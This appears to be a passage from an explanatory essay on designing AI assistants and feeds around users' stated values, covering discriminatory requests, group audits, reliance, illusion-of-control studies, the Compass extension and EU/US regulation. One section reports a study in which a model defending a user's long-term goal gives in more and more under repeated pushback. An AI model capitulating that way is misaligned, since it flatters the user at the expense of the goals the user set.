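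The designer should not replace the first worker's answer with a larger number, since the worker may have good reasons for wanting one evening. But the software can show her that three are available to everyone and prompt her to answer again. If she still says one, the designer should accept it. The employer could also offer every worker at least two evenings and let anyone decline the second, so that nobody has to ask for it.

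### When a designer may refuse a stated value

Some users' statements are a problem because acting on them would harm other people. Suppose a worker tells a scheduling assistant never to give her a shift with Muslim colleagues. If the designer treated this as a limit, the assistant would carry it out more reliably than any model trained on her behaviour.

A designer has good grounds to refuse to act on a user's value when doing so would deny other people something they have a fair claim to, such as work, housing or medical care, because of their group. Being unwise or unpopular isn't enough to rule a value out. If Dana chose to give up sleep for money, most of the harm would fall on her, and the assistant could warn her but should do as she asked. If she asked to avoid a colleague who had harassed her, her reason would be his conduct, not his group. Some requests that mention a group are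 also reasonable, such as a patient asking for a woman to help her bathe.

The software should refuse the request openly and continue to follow the user's other instructions. If it quietly ignored the request, she could not object or explain. The designer should also watch for requests that have the same effect indirectly. "No shifts at the east depot" could exclude the same colleagues if most of them work there, although she may be asking only because she lives on the other side of town.

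The argument against leaving these refusals to designers is strong. Nobody elected the designers, and they work for companies that have their own interests. A company that can block a bigoted request can also block a request not to cross a picket line. Designers may also mistake their own way of life for a moral standard.

*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in behavioural economics. Deferring to people's choices does little to correct their mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction requires assuming what is good for all of them. The paper proposes that algorithms act as thought partners to help people work out what they want. This could help Dana decide between sleep and money, but it would not protect the Muslim colleagues if the worker repeated her request after thinking it over.

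Designers who made software obey every request would still be deciding to let it discriminate on demand. It is better to limit their discretion. They should refuse requests for anything that anti-discrimination law already forbids. For other cases, people from outside the company, including some of those affected, should help write the rules. Voting alone is not enough, since majorities can approve unfair rules. The company should publish the rules, record each refusal and let users appeal to someone other than the designer.

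### An audit by group

To find out who gains and who loses, the company can run the behavioural, stated and combined versions of the assistant and compare the results for each group. It should choose the groups and measures beforehand, so that it cannot pick the comparison that looks best. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Behavioural | Stated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions A later disagreed with | 20% | 12% | 14% |
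| Decisions B later disagreed with | 30% | 32% | 20% |
| Satisfied users in A | 70% | 80% | 79% |
| Satisfied users in B | 69% | 79% | 78% |
| A's average pay per shift | $60 | $64 | $63 |
| B's average pay per shift | $56 | $55 | $60 |

Switching from the behavioural version to the stated one would cut errors across all users from 22% to 16%, but B's errors would rise and its pay would fall. The combined version is best for B and leaves A only slightly worse off. In a real audit, the combined version could do worse, for instance if B's few survey answers led it to correct B's behaviour in the wrong direction.

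Measuring satisfaction alone would not have revealed the problem, since B is almost as satisfied as A with every version. Something similar happened in Anthropic's marketplace. In some runs, the company randomly gave people either a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people never saw the better deal they could have had, and they rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides.

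Small groups are hard to audit as well as to survey. If the company asked each person about one decision, it would need about 610 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 14% and 20%. Group B has only 200 people. Asking each person about several decisions would help somewhat. If the audit finds no significant gap for Group B, the company should report how large a gap it could have missed.

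To check whether the assistant treats equivalent users differently, the company should also change what it knows about a person while keeping the request the same, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with gender. The result may depend on how the auditor signals the person's group, so the auditor should try several kinds of cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested cues to race and gender in requests for medical, salary and legal advice where neither should have affected the answer.

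The same test should be run for wealth. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), 8 of 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier people in every area with usable results, without being told to. For flights, the gap nearly disappeared when three of the models could not read the text of the person's emails. Giving an assistant more of someone's own words can help it understand what she wants, but may also reveal how much she can afford.

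Finally, the audit has to include people who do not use the system. The friends whose posts Facebook moved down had not chosen that ranking, and a survey of the feed's readers would not show what those friends lost. For each benefit to a user, the auditor can ask who might lose as a result and measure what happens to them. If Dana's assistant and a hundred others turn down Friday night shifts within seconds, the manager may give those shifts to workers who have no assistant. Those workers will not appear in the assistant provider's records, so the auditor needs the employer's rotas from before and after workers began using assistants.

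## Earning trust and keeping the record current

Even if an audit shows that the assistant works well for people like Dana, she still has to decide how much to let it do. Designers often say they want users to trust a system, but they can mean several things by trust. Reported confidence is how highly Dana rates the assistant in a survey. Willingness to rely is how much she lets it do, such as answering requests without checking with her. Her reliance is deserved if she leaves decisions to the assistant where it serves her well and overrules it where it doesn't.

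A company can measure confidence with a survey and willingness to rely from its own records, but neither shows whether the reliance is deserved. Suppose the assistant makes 20 decisions, and Dana would endorse 15 of them on reflection. She lets 16 stand and reverses 4. If all four reversals fix bad decisions, she ends up with 19 good outcomes. If she fixes one bad decision and reverses three good ones, she ends up with 13, fewer than the 15 she would have had without stepping in. She relied on the assistant 80% of the time in both cases and may have felt equally confident. People are also poor judges of which agent serves them better, as the lottery experiment showed.

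### Forecasts that people could adjust

People often reject software that is more accurate than they are once they learn that it makes mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use the software if they could adjust its answers. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, which the researchers truthfully told them was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to $5.

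| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 32% |
| Adjust each one by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |

People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model. Yet the researchers found no notable differences in reported confidence between the groups, so a survey about confidence would have missed a large change in people's willingness to use the model.

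The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study with 816 people online, 47% of those who could not change the forecasts chose the model. Of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 or 5 points, 71% chose it in each group, as did 68% of those with a 2-point limit. People with the 2-point limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 points on average.

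A third study, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness lasts after people see the model make mistakes. Participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, and 30% of them then chose to use the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts unchanged. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how badly they might do, which may explain part of the difference.

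In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average. Those who used it unchanged were off by 18.2, those who adjusted it freely by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered unlimited adjustment.

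Participants were right to rely more on the model because it forecast better than they did. But letting people make small adjustments can also lead them to accept a worse adviser. In another experiment, where people could use another person's forecasts, allowing small adjustments raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the algorithm. A designer could therefore get Dana to accept a poor assistant by letting her change its minimum pay by $2.

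Limiting people's adjustments also makes more sense for test scores than for Dana's evenings. A student's score is a fact the model can estimate better than most people. But Dana decides what she wants, and she may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that Sam is ill. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information the algorithm lacks.

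### Controls that please without working

A control can also make users more satisfied without doing what it claims to do. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, gave people a slider that was supposed to filter a Twitter feed by popularity. People with a slider were more satisfied with the feed even when the slider only shuffled the posts. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

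A newer test found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults spend 60 seconds browsing a Twitter feed on topics they had chosen. The researchers randomly gave each participant a working slider, a fake one, a button that just swapped the first two threads, or no control. Some participants with no control saw the posts in random order. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

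Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Among those who did, the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues conclude that people were responding to their expectation that the slider would help. In follow-up experiments with 123 people looking at their own Twitter feeds, about 60% or more used the slider, but the effect on satisfaction was still small.

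The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, while the newer one let people keep scrolling. In the original study, even the fake slider gave people new posts to read when they moved it, so it may have had a real benefit. Hsu and colleagues ruled out several other explanations but did not test this one.

Satisfaction is still not a safe test of a control. In the newer study, the working slider barely raised satisfaction either, so no one could tell from the ratings which slider worked. An auditor has to move the slider and check whether the posts change as the label says they will.

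Features that work may not raise users' ratings of a system. In *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that letting users appeal content removals did not make them see the platform as fairer, more trustworthy or more accountable. A company that kept only the features that raise such ratings would drop appeals, even though an appeal can correct a mistake. Similarly, in *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested changes to TikTok's feed and found that participants most liked splitting it into pages, but this had only subtle effects on their measured sense of agency.

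### Asking people while they watch

Many people never open a settings page or forget about it after the first visit. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people for their preferences as they watch.

In the paper's example, Alice wants more scientific fun facts and fewer video game clips. Compass works with her in four steps:

1. Alice types a short title and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a rubric, a list of the kinds of video that count.
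2. YouTube loads videos shortly before showing them, so Compass has time to describe each one from its title, tags and three still images. It then measures how similar the description is to Alice's rubric.
3. If a video is a borderline match, Compass asks her about it. When she says that a clip about human culture belongs with her fun facts, it adds that category to the rubric. It may also suggest a new preference after she dislikes a video, and it periodically summarizes what she has been watching.
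4. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable videos and then watches and likes some in a background tab, so that YouTube will recommend more of them. If that fails, it inserts videos into her feed itself. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before she sees them.

The rubric made the software slightly worse at matching videos to preferences. On 408 pairs of videos and preferences that participants had labelled, using the rubric instead of the title alone lowered the F1 score, which falls with both false and missed matches, from 0.76 to 0.68. Barua and colleagues kept the rubric because people could read and edit it.

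They then ran a 10-day study with 15 people. Eight used Compass, and seven used a version in which they had to open a separate page to edit their preferences or steer the feed again. Each person could do up to five half-hour sessions.

| | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
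| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in usability. The seven people with the separate page made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Compass users made 92, including 73 in the feed itself. The prompts don't seem to have annoyed them much, since they rated Compass about as easy to use as the quieter version. But Compass made no significant difference to how much unwanted content people saw, or to whether they felt their time was well spent.

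The study does not show that reflection improved the feeds, because Compass also steered YouTube far more often. It averaged 21.5 rounds of simulated viewing per person, compared with 5.9, and inserted 107 videos directly. The match started high and stayed about the same as people made more refinements, but it should have risen if those refinements were driving the improvement. Researchers would have to test prompts without automatic steering and steering without prompts to separate the two effects.

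The sample was also small and unusual. Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, mainly sought people aged 18 to 24, and paid each participant $80. Everyone used a computer, though most people watch short videos on phones. Ten days is also too short to tell whether participants would start ignoring the prompts. The researchers call their results suggestive. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history, and seldom for changes in how they used the feed, such as less compulsive viewing.

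### How a stated goal wears away

Some statements no longer apply once the user has reached the goal behind them. Dana's plan to take about 4 shifts in 10, for example, only matters until she has her deposit. Other statements stop being true after a new job, a baby or an illness. A goal can also weaken through a series of small exceptions, and an assistant that tends to agree with the user may encourage those exceptions.

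In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) created 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with what the user wants now. For example, someone may want to avoid injury but prefer extreme workouts. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended the long-term goal, while another played the user and argued for the immediate wish over ten rounds.

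The defender became more likely to give in as the rounds went on. Giving it a description of the user's personality and circumstances made no significant difference. But it gave in much more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. In the researchers' statistical model, such arguments had about the same effect as four extra rounds of pushback.

Knowing about a user does not always make a model more compliant. When Kelley and Riedl gave nine models single requests for personal advice, adding a description of the user made eight of them more likely to question how the user saw the problem. The description made models more compliant when they had to maintain a position while the user kept disagreeing.

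No real people took part, only one model went through the ten-round test, and another model judged the results. The scenarios also specified that the long-term goal was what the user really wanted. A real assistant cannot assume this, because someone who argues for ten rounds may have changed her mind. The immediate wish can also express a value. Krupskis (2023), in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, gives the example of someone who wants to drink more water but has a soft drink at a party to fit in. An assistant that kept recommending water would ignore that person's wish to fit in.

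As with the Thursday ties, the assistant can treat each exception as a one-off and ask about a new plan only if Dana keeps making them, without having to decide which wish is real. It should also store the plan outside the conversation, so that a long argument on a bad day cannot replace it unnoticed.

### A maintenance routine

Dana's designer can keep the record current with five habits.

Dana should be able to read every statement the assistant uses, with its guesses marked as guesses. If she corrects nothing, that is weak evidence that the record is right. In Mendez's bachelor's thesis, *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning* (2023), 15 people each checked a model of their values built from their own answers, and the median number of corrections was zero. The median was six in Krupskis's companion project, which asked people to compare options. The procedures differed,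 so the reason for the difference is unclear. The people who changed nothing may have had accurate models, or they may not have looked closely. As with her swing weights, it helps to show Dana a consequence of the record, such as "I would turn down $90 this Thursday".

**Date each statement, and say when to ask again.** With invented details, her record might look like this:

| Statement | Source | Last confirmed | Ask again |
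|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 shifts in 10 until I have the deposit | Dana | April 20 | June 1, or when she has the deposit |
| Tuesday evenings free | Dana and Sam | March 4 | September 1 |
| Would rather sleep on Thursdays when Sam is out | Guess, from three refusals | Never | Before using it |

The assistant can let Dana report a change, such as a new baby, whenever she likes, and ask "Has anything changed?" on the review date or when her choices shift. It does not need to read her messages for signs of a change. If she still meant to accept 40% of requests, and each acceptance were independent, she would accept seven or more in only about one of every 18 sets of ten requests. Seven acceptances out of ten would therefore be a good reason to ask her, but not to change the plan without asking.

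Dana should be able to delete a statement, and the assistant should then recalculate whatever it worked out from it. Removing "4 shifts in 10" from the screen isn't enough if the assistant's estimate still starts from Beta(4,6).

**Log the decisions that followed or overrode a statement.** For example:

| Date | Decision | Relevant statement | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, May 7 | Declined $60 | 4 shifts in 10 | Followed | Assistant |
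| Tuesday, May 12 | Accepted $150 | Tuesday agreement | Overrode | Dana, after a reminder |
| Thursday, May 21 | Accepted $95 | 4 shifts in 10 | Overrode | Assistant, because of the pay |

Dana knows about the Tuesday shift because she chose it, but without the log she might never learn that the assistant set her plan aside on May 21. She can also use the log to check whether she should rely on the assistant, by reviewing the decisions she left to it and counting the ones she regrets.

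Krupskis warns that someone with an accurate model of a person's values could use it to manipulate that person. A log of every time Dana gave in would be especially useful to an employer trying to fill shifts. The designer should delete old entries, keep the log away from her manager, and store no more about Sam than the assistant needs.

### What platforms offer and what the law requires

Few of the controls on large platforms let people describe a whole feed. Instagram's and Facebook's "Your Algorithm" lets users add or remove interests. A "not interested" button applies to one post at a time, and users have to guess what the platform infers from it. Bluesky lets people build entire feeds, but Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. Compass accepts fuller descriptions, but it has to act on them by imitating a user's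 clicks, because it works without YouTube's cooperation.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests.

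The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted guidance on this choice in September 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says that platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling, and honour what they choose. While a user has the version without profiling on, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile her. Otherwise it could keep learning from her clicks and use what it learned as soon as she switched back.

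None of this obliges a platform to ask people what they value, since it can meet the duty with a chronological feed. A feed ranked by someone's stated values might even count as profiling if the platform stores those values and uses them to predict which posts that person will like. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports parts of the maintenance routine, because it gives people the right to see and correct their personal data and, in many cases, to have it deleted.

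EU regulators are also examining how behavioural feeds affect people. In November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission is concerned about repeated recommendations of similar videos, based on users' past interactions, on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The Commission believes TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it, but has not yet ruled that TikTok broke the law. It had already raised concerns about infinite scroll and autoplay in February, and about the protection of minors in July.

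Some American states distinguish between content that people ask for and content that a platform picks by tracking them. In 2024, California and New York passed laws restricting "addictive feeds" for minors, meaning feeds that select posts using information about the user or their device. Both laws make an exception for media that the user has expressly and unambiguously requested. Lawsuits and rule-making have affected when and how the laws apply, so a company has to check which parts are in force.

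Following an account is clearly a request for its posts, but it is less clear whether "more videos about space" is a request for any particular video, because the exceptions refer to specific media and to the people who post them. A platform that logs which statement led to each recommendation could at least show what a user had asked for. This would be much harder if the platform combined her words and clicks into a single score.
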